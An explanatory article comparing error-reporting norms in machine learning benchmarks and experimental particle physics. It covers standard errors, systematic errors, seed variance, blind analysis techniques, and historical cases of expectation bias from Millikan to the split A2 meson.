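# How error reporting norms differ between machine learning and experimental physics

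## What an error bar, a systematic error and a blind analysis are

Error reporting means publishing a measured number with an estimate of how far it may be from the truth. Experimental particle physicists normally give two such estimates, one for chance and one for possible faults in the apparatus or the assumptions. They also often settle every step of the analysis before anyone has seen the result. Machine learning researchers have more often published a single score. Neither field's habits are universal, and practice in machine learning has shifted since about 2017.

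A recent measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists discovered in 2012, is typical of the physics habit. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *A measurement of the Higgs boson mass in the diphoton decay channel*, used one of the large detectors at the CERN laboratory near Geneva and gave the mass as

> 125.13 ± 0.10 (stat) ± 0.12 (syst) GeV

A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass; a proton weighs slightly less than one. The figure marked "stat" is the statistical error, and the one marked "syst" is the systematic error. The paper splits the systematic error into eight parts, measured in thousandths of a GeV. The largest is 74, from the limited number of events available to calibrate the detector, and the smallest is 3, from the sharpness of its energy readings. Independent errors partly cancel, so physicists square them, add the squares and take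 the square root. This gives 117 for the eight parts, and 153, or 0.15 GeV, once the statistical error of 98 is included.

Machine learning researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, introduced a new language model with a table of nineteen such comparisons and set the best score in each row in bold. Three of the rows, cut down to four models, look like this:

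| Benchmark | Opus-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.4 | **94.1** | 92.9 | 90.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 89.1 | 88.8 | 88.3 | **90.6** |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | **74.2** |

No score has an error of either kind beside it, and the accompanying text describes the 74.2 as "surpassing" the 74.0 and the 73.0. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the DeepSWE results, counts 113 tasks in the benchmark. DeepSeek-AI ran eight attempts at each task, or 904 in total, so a lead of 0.2 points amounts to about two attempts.

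Some machine learning tables do better. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that work on spreadsheet-like data, gives a standard deviation with each average and bolds every method that did not differ significantly from the best one in a statistical test.

### Statistical and systematic error

Suppose someone measures the edge of a table repeatedly with a ruler. The readings differ slightly because the person lines up the ruler differently each time, but the average of a hundred readings varies less than a single reading does. Statistical error is the uncertainty that comes from having a finite number of observations, and it shrinks as that number grows.

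Now suppose that the printer made every centimetre on the ruler 1% too long. A table 120 cm long will measure 118.8 cm, and averaging a thousand careful readings will only bring the result closer to 118.8 cm. Systematic error is a bias from the instrument, the setup or the assumptions, and more observations of the same kind do not remove it. Real rulers can have this fault. In *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, Seryakov recalls buying two rulers with centimetres of different lengths from a bookshop while teaching experimental physics.

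"Error" in these phrases means uncertainty, not a mistake. *Systematic Errors*, Barlow's guide for physicists, illustrates the difference with a steel ruler that was calibrated at 15 °C but used in a warmer room, where it has expanded. If the experimenter knows both temperatures and how fast steel expands, a correction removes the bias and leaves no systematic error. If the experimenter never thinks of expansion, the result contains a mistake that readers cannot detect from the paper's numbers. If the experimenter knows about the expansion but knows the room's temperature only to within a few degrees, the correction is uncertain, and physicists print that remaining uncertainty after the second ±. A published systematic error therefore covers only the biases that somebody thought of.

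The words "of the same kind" are in the definition because data of a different kind can reduce a systematic error. The largest systematic error in the Higgs measurement comes from a shortage of calibration data, namely decays of another particle, the Z boson, which the physicists used to check the detector's energy scale. Recording more Higgs bosons would not reduce that error.

### Standard error, confidence interval and sigma

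An error bar is a range around a result, written with a ± sign or drawn as a line on a graph. For statistical error, its usual unit is the standard error, which is the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) that an estimate would show if someone repeated the whole experiment many times. Researchers can estimate the standard error from the spread within a single experiment. The average of n independent observations, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard error of σ/√n.

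For questions marked right or wrong the formula becomes simpler still. Score a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, and let p be the chance of a right answer. The average squared distance from p is then p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which reduces to p(1−p), so the standard error of the score is

> √( p(1−p) / n )

Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving it takes four times as many questions. For a score of 74.2% on 113 tasks, the formula gives an error of about 4.1 points, roughly twenty times the winning margin on DeepSWE. Running each task eight times averages out some of the luck within a task, so 4.1 is an upper limit, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 113 tasks.

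This figure can mislead when used to judge a ranking, because all the models attempted the same tasks and an unusually hard selection would lower all their scores together. *Error bars*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, gives the example of a model that beats another by 0.1 on every one of 1,000 test cases. It is plainly the better model, even if the separate standard errors are as large as 0.5. The notes therefore recommend calculating the difference on each case and then the standard error of those differences. This can't be done from DeepSeek-AI's comparison table, which contains only totals.

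Even when nobody has made a mistake, a bar of ±1 standard error misses the true value about a third of the time, which is more often than many readers expect. Over many repetitions, the average of a large number of independent answers follows a bell curve centred on the true value, and the standard error is the standard deviation of that curve. About 68% of the averages fall within one standard deviation of the centre. A bar of ±1.96 standard errors covers the true value 95% of the time.

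That wider bar is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that it comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. People often misread the 95% as the probability that one particular published interval contains the true value. The figure holds only if all the error is statistical. For example, measurements with the misprinted ruler can give very narrow intervals around 118.8 cm that exclude the table's real length every time.

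Physicists call one standard deviation a sigma, and use it to measure how far a result lies from what chance would give. The new Higgs mass, for instance, differs by 1.2 sigma from the value the same collaboration obtained earlier from lower-energy collisions. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 23% of the time, so the two measurements agree.

According to the Edinburgh notes, a bare ± in machine learning is often ambiguous because some authors report a standard deviation between runs and others a standard error from the finite test set. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, reproduces a conference checklist on error bars. Under the checklist, authors should state which sources of variation their bars capture and say so if the bars show one sigma. If they have not verified that the errors are normally distributed, they should preferably label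 the bars "2-sigma" rather than claim 96% confidence.

### Where chance enters machine learning

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training program first sets the weights at random. It then works through the examples in small batches, usually in shuffled order. For each batch, it compares the model's outputs with the desired ones and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the discrepancy. Training stops when performance no longer improves or the budget runs out. Researchers then score the model on a held-out test set, which is data they kept out of training. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) describes the custom of regarding the approach with the higher test score as superior.

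Training a model involves chance in both the initial weights and the order of the data. A language model also involves chance each time it answers. It computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software uses these probabilities to pick one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the pick differs from the most likely choice. The same model can therefore answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another.

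Computers produce random numbers from a formula, and the seed is the formula's starting number. Fixing the seed fixes the initial weights, the shuffling and the random draws, so a second run should repeat the first, but it may not. According to the Edinburgh notes, graphics processors can round numbers differently from run to run, depending on how they schedule parallel work, and this can affect the results as much as changing the initial weights.

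Seed variance is the spread of results when someone reruns the same experiment with different seeds. It differs from the standard error of a test score, which concerns how one finished model would do on further questions. Seed variance concerns whether training again with the same method would yield a model as good. A researcher who trains with many seeds can average it out like any statistical error. Adding test questions does not reduce it, so when a researcher trains with only one seed, it acts as a systematic error in claims about the method, like the misprint on the ruler.

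In physics, a nuisance parameter is an unknown quantity that affects a measurement without being its target. Forde and Paganini (2019), in the position paper *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, proposed treating the initial weights, the choice of dataset and the training settings as nuisance parameters. They also suspected that a significant share of papers claiming a record had no statistical power to measure the improvement they reported, but they did not count such papers.

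### Blind analysis

In a blind analysis, physicists fix every step of the analysis before they see the result, then uncover it and publish whatever they find. Roodman explains in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that people who can see the result tend to search for faults while it differs from what they expect and stop once it agrees. Physicists cannot quantify this bias afterwards and include it among the systematic errors, so they try to prevent it by blinding the analysis.

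In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the clinicians know who received the treatment, because that knowledge could change how patients feel and how clinicians care for them. Blinding in physics is aimed only at the analysts, because a subatomic particle decays in the same way whatever anyone hopes. It can still be built into the apparatus. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes running the clock that timed the detectors at a slightly wrong, secret rate.

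### One score, written in two ways

In an invented example, a language model answers 360 of 500 questions correctly, or 72%. The standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500), about 2.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 76%. The researchers then reword the prompts (the instructions that come with each question) without changing their meaning, and the score falls 3 points to 69%.

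The shift can't be dismissed as noise just because it is only one and a half standard errors. Both wordings used the same 500 questions, so the luck of which questions came up cancels out. Barlow makes this point about cross-checks in physics, where two analyses of the same data should agree much more closely than the statistical error. The random drawing of answers could still produce a shift by chance, and the researchers can measure that by running the original wording several times.

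If the shift survives, they need a rule for turning it into an error. The Higgs measurement offers a simple one. When the CMS Collaboration found that including a certain interference effect in the simulation moved the mass by 27 thousandths of a GeV, it counted the whole difference as a systematic error. Treated in the same way, the test result becomes

> 72.0 ± 2.0 (stat) ± 3.0 (syst) %

while a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score, would show

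> 72.0

Suppose another model scores 70.0 on the benchmark. Someone reading the leaderboard would conclude that the first model is better. Someone reading the physicist's version would note that two equally good models, tested on separate sets of 500 questions, would differ by 2 points or more about half the time by chance, and that another wording might reverse the order. They would conclude that the ranking is unsettled and ask for a question-by-question comparison under several wordings.

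The two versions also suggest different next steps. With one score and no errors, a larger test looks like the natural improvement. The separate errors show how little it would achieve:

| Questions | Statistical error | Systematic error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Asking a hundred times as many questions would cut the combined error by only a sixth. Testing more wordings would show how much the score depends on phrasing. Seryakov also accepts narrowing the claim to "72% with this wording", which needs no allowance for other wordings.

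Real shifts can be larger than the invented one. DeepSeek-AI tested its model on the DeepSWE benchmark with eight configurations of agent software, the programs that let a model open files and run commands, and changed nothing else. The scores ranged from 65.5 to 74.2. The comparison table reports 74.2, the score from the software that the benchmark's official setup requires. That number is right for a claim about the official setup, but a claim about how well the model writes software in general would have to allow for the 8.7-point spread.

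## Physics to the 1980s: biased constants and false particles

Physicists learned to distrust their own results after two kinds of failure. The measured values of some constants were off by several times their published errors and took years to reach the true value. In other cases, several laboratories reported the same new particle, which turned out not to exist.

### The charge of the electron

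In 1913 the American physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops move through air in an electric field. To calculate the charge from a drop's speed, he needed the viscosity of air, which determines how strongly air resists the drop. His value for the viscosity was wrong, and this systematic error affected every drop, so his result was 0.6% too low.

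According to *Cargo Cult Science*, Feynman's (1974) commencement address at Caltech, each measurement after Millikan's came out slightly higher than the one before, until the values settled at a new level. Experimenters who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a reason to reject it, while those who got a number close to his didn't look so hard.

The published values only partly support this. *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists the values its author could trace. The last column of the selection below shows how far each result is from today's value of 1.6022, in units of that result's published error.

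| Year | Experimenter and method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) | Distance from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan, oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 | 3.4 errors below |
| 1928 | Wadlund, X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 | 4.3 errors below |
| 1929 | Bäcklin, X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 | 0.7 errors below |
| 1931 | Bearden, X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 | 0.9 errors above |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg, oil drops | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 | 6.4 errors below |

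The values do climb, but in only three steps, and the third overshoots. The list has no new measurement between 1917 and 1928, so much of the delay may have been due to a lack of new data. The climb also coincides with a change of method. X-ray measurements did not depend on the viscosity of air, and an oil-drop experiment in 1936 still gave a lower value than Millikan's. Wadlund's result fits Feynman's story best, because it used the new method and still almost exactly matched the old value. But one result can't establish a habit, and a list of published values does not include values that people threw away.

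The evidence about Millikan himself is better. Jeng recounts in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that Millikan claimed in print to have included every drop from 60 consecutive days. His notebook shows that he left out a number of them, many of them after calculating the charge. Sometimes the equipment had plainly failed, but he excluded a few drops only because the charge was too far from the value he believed in.

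### Deciding when to stop

An experimenter can also bias a result without discarding anything, by choosing when to stop checking. The historian Peter Galison studied such choices in *How Experiments End* (1987). Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* quotes him as saying that an experiment has "no strictly logical termination point". There is always another possible fault to investigate, so experimenters stop when they believe the result is sound, a judgment that depends on their skill, equipment and prior beliefs.

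One of Galison's cases is a 1915 experiment by Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas. They magnetised an iron cylinder, measured how much it twisted, and calculated the g-factor, which is the ratio of the electrons' magnetism to their rotation in suitable units. Their theory predicted 1, and they reported 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2, which differs from their result by nearly ten times the error they reported. According to Jeng, the American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, Barnett repeated the work and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

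Galison suggests that Einstein and de Haas corrected the faults that pushed their answer up but not those that pushed it down. Each correction could have been justified, and the bias would come only from stopping once the answer reached 1.

The speed of light may be another example. Klein and Roodman point to four measurements from 1930 to 1940 that used different techniques but lay about 17 kilometres per second from the later value. A later review of those experiments includes the speculation that the investigator "continues to search until he gets a result close to the accepted value".

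### Measurements that follow earlier averages

Since 1975, the Particle Data Group, which compiles and averages published measurements of particles, has occasionally plotted the history of its averages. The latest set, *History plots* (2024), shows several particle properties against the date of each edition. If all the error estimates were right, the values would scatter around a constant level, but some of the plots show trends or large jumps. In 1980, in a passage that Jeng reproduces, the group wrote that there was "a germ of truth" in the old joke about the experimenter who fights systematic errors until the result agrees with earlier ones, and then publishes.

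These plots can't show bias by themselves. Each average reuses most of the data in the one before, so neighbouring points would agree even if no experimenter had known the others' results. Klein and Roodman therefore went back to the individual measurements of four quantities: the lifetimes of the neutron and the short-lived kaon, the mass of the Lambda particle, and a ratio that describes how neutrons decay. They compared each measurement with the average at the time and with the 2004 average.

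For the comparison they used a statistic called chi-squared:

> χ² = sum of ( (measurement − reference value) / published error )²

If the reference value is right and the error estimates are accurate, each term averages about 1. The total should then be close to the number of independent comparisons, called the degrees of freedom.

| Reference value | χ² | Degrees of freedom | Typical distance |
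|---|---|---|---|
| Average at the time | 131.2 | 83 | 1.3 published errors |
| Average of 2004 | 249.7 | 82 | 1.7 published errors |

Oser (2010) labelled these figures "follow the leader" in *Blind Analyses*, a lecture to physicists in Vancouver. The pattern is real in this sample. An early average has its own error, so independent measurements should lie no closer to it than to the true value, but these measurements lay closer to the early average. It is less clear that the experimenters were following earlier results. Klein and Roodman call the effect "not striking" and warn that they hand-picked the four quantities. They add that experiments using a common technique can share an undiscovered fault, which would produce the same pattern. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that the big shifts coincide with big gains in accuracy, and so with new techniques,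 leaving no visible sign of bias. Under either explanation, the published errors were too small, since even 131.2 is well above 83.

A shared fault is a less natural explanation when results agree too well. Jeng describes Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff's study of measurements comparing the theoretical ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, with the standard ohm kept by a US government laboratory. Everyone knew the ratio should be 1. The results clustered so tightly around 1 that the chance of such agreement was 1 in 200, given their published error estimates. Overcautious error estimates could also explain this, but experimenters had underestimated their errors for the other constants in the study.

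The measured mass of one particle shows how experiments can come to agree on a wrong value. In 1977 a group in Hamburg reported a new particle, then called the F meson, with a mass of about 2.02 or 2.03 GeV. A CERN experiment found 2.020 ± 0.010, and a third group found 2.017 ± 0.025. In 1983 an American collaboration, CLEO, measured 1.970 ± 0.005 ± 0.005, and other experiments soon confirmed it. Stone recounts in *Pathological Science* that he and another physicist had to persuade CLEO that its own result was right. Their colleagues made them explain what might have gone wrong in each earlier experiment. Stone suspects that the groups that agreed with the Hamburg mass trusted their weak signals more because of that agreement.

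The Particle Data Group has a partial remedy for errors that are too small. When N measurements of a quantity disagree by more than their errors allow, it multiplies the error of their average by a scale factor:

> S = √( χ² / (N − 1) )

The divisor is N − 1 because the average comes from the same data, which leaves one fewer independent comparison. For example, three invented measurements of 10, 10 and 13, each with an error of 1, have an average of 11 with an error of 1/√3, or 0.58. The distances from the average are −1, −1 and 2, so χ² is 6 and S is √(6/2), or 1.73. Multiplying the error by S gives a published average of 11.0 ± 1.0.

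The scale factor widens the error only when measurements disagree. The first three measurements of the F meson's mass agreed with one another, so the rule would not have widened their error. The rule also does not identify which measurement is wrong. In a passage from its 2004 review that Science 2.0 reprinted, the group warned that it is "not infrequent" for the outlying result to be right and the main body of data wrong.

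### The split A2 meson

In 1964 physicists discovered the A2 meson, a particle that decays almost as soon as it forms. They recognised it by a peak near 1.3 GeV in a histogram, a chart of how many collisions gave each mass. A team at CERN then fired pions, which are light, short-lived particles, at protons. The team measured the recoiling protons to calculate the mass of whatever else each collision had produced. In 1965 its histogram had a dip in the middle of the A2 peak, as if there were two particles of nearly equal mass.

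The early dip was weak, so the team improved its apparatus, and in 1967 it reported a dip of six sigma. A different arrangement of detectors gave about five sigma in 1968. Three smaller experiments elsewhere reported splittings of 2.5 to 2.9 sigma. The result mattered because the quark model, which explained the other mesons well, could not accommodate a second particle of this kind. Schubelin, a member of the CERN team, called the splitting "all but certain" in *The puzzle of the A2 meson*, a magazine article of November 1970.

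That spring, a group at Berkeley had found a single peak using a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which particles leave visible trails. The group could measure masses to within about 0.005 GeV, and its data fitted a single peak acceptably but a split peak very badly. Schubelin answered that a split peak would fit acceptably if the group used a narrower range of masses or assumed a different background. He added that many faults can blur a real dip, so a splitting is much easier to miss than to see. His argument holds if the dip is real, but it gave physicists a reason to doubt only the experiments that found no dip.

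Other groups then came forward with single peaks, and new experiments found no split. According to Stone, nobody was mentioning the split by the 1972 conference on mesons.

Stone later asked Schubelin what had happened. Schubelin said that whenever a run did not show the dip, the team checked the apparatus and "always found something wrong". Stone asked whether they had also checked it when they did see the dip, and Schubelin didn't answer. Oser says the detector was so complicated that the team could find a reason to reject any run, and that in practice they used the presence of the dip to select their data. Stone presents this selection as one of several possible explanations he had heard, and his account rests on a remembered conversation.

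Selecting runs in this way can produce a highly significant false dip. Suppose that there is no real dip, and that the count in the middle of the peak fluctuates up in half the runs and down in the other half. A team that keeps only the downward runs will see an average dip of 0.8 sigma in each. The total dip grows in proportion to the number of runs kept, while the expected noise grows only as the square root of that number, so the combined significance is 0.8 times the square root of the number kept. After keeping 57 runs, the team has a six-sigma dip made entirely of noise, and adding more runs selected the same way makes it more significant.

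Much milder selection also makes false signals more likely. Oser simulated a physicist who adjusts ten selection rules, each within a narrow and reasonable range, to make a potential signal as clear as possible. In data containing no signal, this raised the chance of a three-sigma result from 0.2% to 4.5%.

The other groups' dips need a separate explanation. Stone says that most groups that saw no dip kept quiet because they had fewer data or less precise detectors than CERN. He guesses that groups that saw a slight dip tried different subsets of their data until they had something publishable.

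### Rosenfeld's count and the five-sigma rule

Physicists could also discover false particles without rejecting any data, by examining enough histograms. Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, estimated how many such discoveries to expect. Bubble-chamber groups around the world were measuring about 2 million collisions a year. Combining the particles from each collision in pairs, threes and larger groups gave about 35 million masses to plot. A typical histogram held 2,500 masses, so physicists drew roughly 15,000 histograms a year.

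A typical histogram had 40 columns, and a false peak could start almost anywhere and be one, two or more columns wide. Rosenfeld admitted he could not count these possibilities well, because experienced physicists ignored many of them. He settled on ten per histogram, the low end of his range of 10 to 100. That gave 150,000 places a year where a random fluctuation could look like a particle.

| Height of peak | Chance at one place | False peaks expected per year |
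|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 1 in 740 | about 200 |
| 4 sigma | 1 in 32,000 | about 5 |
| 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.04, or one in 23 years |

These probabilities cover only upward fluctuations, since a dip in the background would not look like a new particle. Rosenfeld advised theorists to "wait for nearly 5σ effects". He thought experimenters could publish smaller peaks but should treat them as a reason to repeat the experiment. He also complained that papers cited earlier sightings of a peak but left out the experiments that had failed to find it.

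His colleague Gerry Lynch had written a program, called Game, for physicists who arrived with a four-sigma peak. It generated 100 random histograms from a smooth curve with no particle in it and hid the physicist's real histogram among them. When Lynch's colleagues picked the most surprising histogram, they often chose one of the random ones.

Rosenfeld's argument leads to a general correction. Let the local p-value be the chance that background alone would produce a peak at least this high at one particular place. The chance of no such peak there is 1 − p. If physicists search N independent places, the chance of no such peak anywhere is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The global p-value, which is the chance of at least one, is therefore

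> global p = 1 − (1 − local p)^N ≈ N × local p

The approximation holds when N × p is much smaller than 1, because two or more false peaks are then very unlikely. For a five-sigma peak and Rosenfeld's 150,000 places, it gives about 4%. For 100 places and a local p-value of 1%, the product is 1, so the approximation fails, and the full formula gives 63%. A peak is less surprising if it could have appeared in many other places, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect.

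*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the five-sigma rule, now a general convention, to these searches of the 1960s. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, reports that journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" for anything weaker. Experience has supported their caution, because many three- and four-sigma signals have disappeared as data accumulated, including the 750 GeV excess described in *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019).

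The correction depends on what counts as "elsewhere". Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, point out that a student might count only the range of masses in one analysis, while the head of the experiment might count every analysis the collaboration has done. By convention, physicists correct for the range the analyst searched and rely on the high threshold to cover the rest. Grosso and colleagues recommend stating the range used for every global p-value.

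The threshold has to account for chance peaks across many searches. Reisch and Golling (2026), in *The Search Budget of the BSM Resonance Program*, counted 7,875 independent places to look for a new particle in 290 papers from ATLAS, one of the large CERN experiments. Chance alone should have produced about 11 three-sigma peaks and only 0.002 five-sigma peaks. The papers' abstracts report six three-sigma peaks. A local five-sigma peak has a significance of about 2.7 sigma when the whole programme is taken into account.

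All these calculations assume that only chance can produce a false signal. The split A2 passed the five-sigma threshold, but the team was selecting its runs, which no correction for the number of places searched would have revealed.

### An angle hidden from the experimenter

Frank Dunnington had already found a way to guard against his own expectations in the early 1930s, when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. Earlier experiments had given widely different values for this ratio. His result was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector, so he asked his machinist to build the apparatus with an angle near, but not exactly, 340 degrees and not to tell him the exact value.

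Dunnington could still study his data and correct for faults, but he couldn't know the final answer. If the true angle was one degree larger than he assumed, the ratio would be 0.3% larger. Roodman writes that Dunnington measured the angle accurately only when he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish. In his paper, Dunnington warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value" by looking for corrections that move a result in the desired direction.

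Few physicists followed his example for decades, and Klein and Roodman date the modern use of blind analysis to about 1990. William Fairbank's group had already used it in the early 1980s, after measuring the electric charge on small niobium spheres and finding values very close to one third of an electron's charge. Quarks carry charges in thirds, but nobody had ever found one outside a larger particle. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested adding a secret random number to each charge until the analysis was finished, and the group tried this on new data. When it removed the random numbers, Jeng reports, the charges were 0.189 and 0.253, each with an error of 0.02, and neither was close to a third.

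## Physics since the 1990s: blind analysis and lists of systematic errors

Frank Dunnington hid his answer by leaving one angle unmeasured. Modern detectors rarely allow this, because physicists have to calibrate them while the experiment is running. Since about 1990, particle physicists have instead hidden their answers in the data or the software. They also publish an itemised list of systematic errors with each major measurement. Blinding keeps the analysts' expectations out of the result, and the list allows for known weaknesses in the apparatus and the assumptions, but neither gives much protection against a fault nobody has thought of.

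### Hiding the signal region

The E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory looked for kaons that decayed into an electron and a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, predicted no such decays, so a handful of events could have been a discovery. Klein and Roodman warn that almost any event looks unusual if someone examines it closely enough. An experimenter who can see the candidate events can therefore find a reason to keep or reject each one.

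The team used simulations to work out where the decays would appear on a plot of the two particles' combined mass against their sideways momentum. It drew a box around that region, hid every event inside, and tuned its selection rules on the events outside. When the rules were final, the team looked inside the box, found no events, and published an upper limit on how often the decay occurs.

This method suits searches for rare processes if physicists know where the signal would appear and can estimate the background there from neighbouring events. They make the hidden box slightly larger than the expected signal region so they can still adjust the final boundary without looking inside. Harrison, in the talk *Blind Analysis*, recommends tuning the rules on half of the neighbouring and simulated events and using the other half to estimate the background and the share of real signals that the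 rules keep. Otherwise the rules may fit random fluctuations in the events used to tune them.

The search for the Higgs boson used a hidden region too. According to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*, data collected up to the end of 2011 had hinted at a particle near 125 GeV. Physicists hid that range of masses in the next batch of data, checked their model on the rest, and then applied the same model to the hidden range.

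### Hiding the answer behind an offset

Hiding a region of the data doesn't help when everyone knows the signal exists and the goal is to measure its exact size. KTeV, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, had this problem in measuring ε′/ε, a number that describes a slight difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays. The results of two earlier experiments differed by roughly 2.5 sigma, and anyone who saw KTeV's answer during the analysis would have known which result it favoured.

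KTeV's software therefore displayed

> displayed value = (+1 or −1) × measured value + C

A random number generator set the sign and the constant C, and the software hid both. C came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.006, while KTeV was aiming for an error of 0.0001 or 0.0002. The analysts could therefore learn almost nothing about the actual result from the displayed value.

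Suppose that, in units of ten-thousandths, the measured value is 20, the secret sign is minus and C is 35, so the screen shows 15. If the physicists then correct a fault and the measured value rises to 23, the screen shows 12. They can see that the correction changed the result by 3, but not whether it moved the result towards an earlier measurement. They can also see the statistical error, because neither the sign nor C changes it.

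An offset suits precise measurements of a single number that does not come directly from a count. It isn't enough when a graph would reveal the answer. BaBar, an experiment at the SLAC laboratory in California, compared the decay times of B mesons and their antimatter counterparts, and the difference was visible on a plot. Roodman describes how the collaboration reversed the time axis for one of the two groups and shifted the zero point by a secret amount. The collaboration later found that plotting the two groups as one hid the difference just as well.

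### Altering or dividing the sample

In a counting experiment, analysts can work out the result from the number of events, so physicists may need to change that number to keep the result hidden. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada counted neutrons that neutrinos from the Sun knocked loose in a tank of heavy water. Muons from space also release neutrons, so the observatory normally discarded everything recorded in the 20 seconds after a muon. For its blind analysis, it kept the data from a short interval of secret length that this rule would have excluded, which added an unknown number of neutrons released by muons to the count.

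Adding events doesn't fully hide the true count, because analysts know it can't be higher than the count they see. The observatory therefore also removed a secret fraction of all events, between 20% and 40%. After restoring the true sample, it measured a neutrino flux of 4.90 million per square centimetre per second, which agreed within errors with the 5.09 million from an earlier analysis.

Physicists on LUX, an underground search for dark matter, needed to look at all their data to recognise stray background particles, so they could not hide a region of it from themselves. Symmetry reports that colleagues outside the analysis instead mixed in simulated signals and did not reveal which events were fake until the end.

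Physicists can also divide the data, developing the analysis on a small open portion and then applying it unchanged to the rest, much as machine learning researchers use a held-out test set. This is the most practical method when searching for a new particle of unknown mass, because there is no obvious place to put a hidden box. The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO tuned one search on 10% of its data and left that portion out of the final result. Oser describes a group that believed it had found a new particle in collisions of heavy atomic nuclei. When the group divided new data this way, the hidden portion did not confirm the particle.

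### BaBar's rules

BaBar had about 600 members and was possibly the first large collaboration to adopt blinding enthusiastically, according to Porter, in *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*. Analysts there normally needed permission to uncover a result. Harrison writes that before asking for it, they presented the analysis to a working group of colleagues. They had to explain how they had chosen the selection rules and studied the background. They also gave the expected number of background events, the share of real signals that the rules would keep, the expected statistical error and an estimate of the systematic errors. For a prominent result, the collaboration might hold an "unblinding party" at which someone ran the crucial code in front of everyone.

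BaBar also had a policy for reusing an analysis after new data arrived. Physicists often wanted to add the new events and improve the selection rules at the same time, although they had already seen the old result. The collaboration allowed this, preferably using quantities that nobody had studied closely in the hidden region, but Porter says it no longer called the new result blind.

Blinding does not oblige anyone to publish a result they know to be wrong. Klein and Roodman give the example of a team that unblinds its data and finds obvious background events that a forgotten selection rule would have removed. The team may keep the events and count them as background, or apply the missing rule and work out how this affects the statistics. It should preferably choose between these options before unblinding, and its paper must say which rules were added afterwards. Oser advises publishing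 the original blind result alongside the corrected one.

### How physicists build an error budget

Blinding deals only with bias from the analysts. Physicists need a systematic error budget for everything else, and the muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab provides a detailed one. A muon behaves like a small spinning magnet. In a magnetic field, its spin direction rotates at a rate that depends on a number called g. The simplest theory gives g = 2, but particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon make g slightly larger. An undiscovered particle could change g further.

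The experiment stored muons in a magnetic ring about 14 metres across and recorded the particles from their decays. It divided the rate at which the muons' spins rotated, relative to their motion around the ring, by a frequency that measures the field. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, list the following systematic errors for the last three runs, in parts per billion (ppb):

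| Source | Error (ppb) |
|---|---|
| Extracting the rotation rate from the decays | 30 |
| Electric fields that hold the muons in the ring | 27 |
| Vertical movement of the muons | 9 |
| Changes in which muons the detectors register | 15 |
| Different lifetimes of faster and slower muons | 27 |
| Muons lost from the ring | 2 |
| Mapping and tracking the magnetic field | 34 |
| Calibrating the magnetic probes | 34 |
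| Brief fields from the injection magnets | 22 |
| Vibrations of electrically charged plates | 20 |
| **Total** | **76** |

Physicists usually estimate a systematic error by changing an uncertain input and seeing how far the result moves. For a small change, this is the same as multiplying the input's uncertainty by the result's sensitivity to it. Steel, for instance, expands by about 12 parts per million for each degree, so a steel ruler whose temperature is known only to within 3 degrees has a length uncertain by about 36 parts per million. When the uncertain input is a choice of method, physicists can compare the alternatives. The muon team had measured the field at a limited number of points, so it filled the gaps using three different mathematical curves and compared the results.

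A direct measurement can replace a cautious estimate. The device that mapped the field disturbed it slightly when parked, which contributed 22 ppb to the error in earlier runs. After the team measured the disturbance, this contribution fell to 2 ppb. But further study can also show that an error was underestimated. When the team checked its magnetic calibration against helium-based instruments, it found a difference of 1.7 sigma, and early comparisons with another group's water-based probes were inconsistent. The team added a 25 ppb error to cover these problems, and the total systematic error of the field measurement rose.

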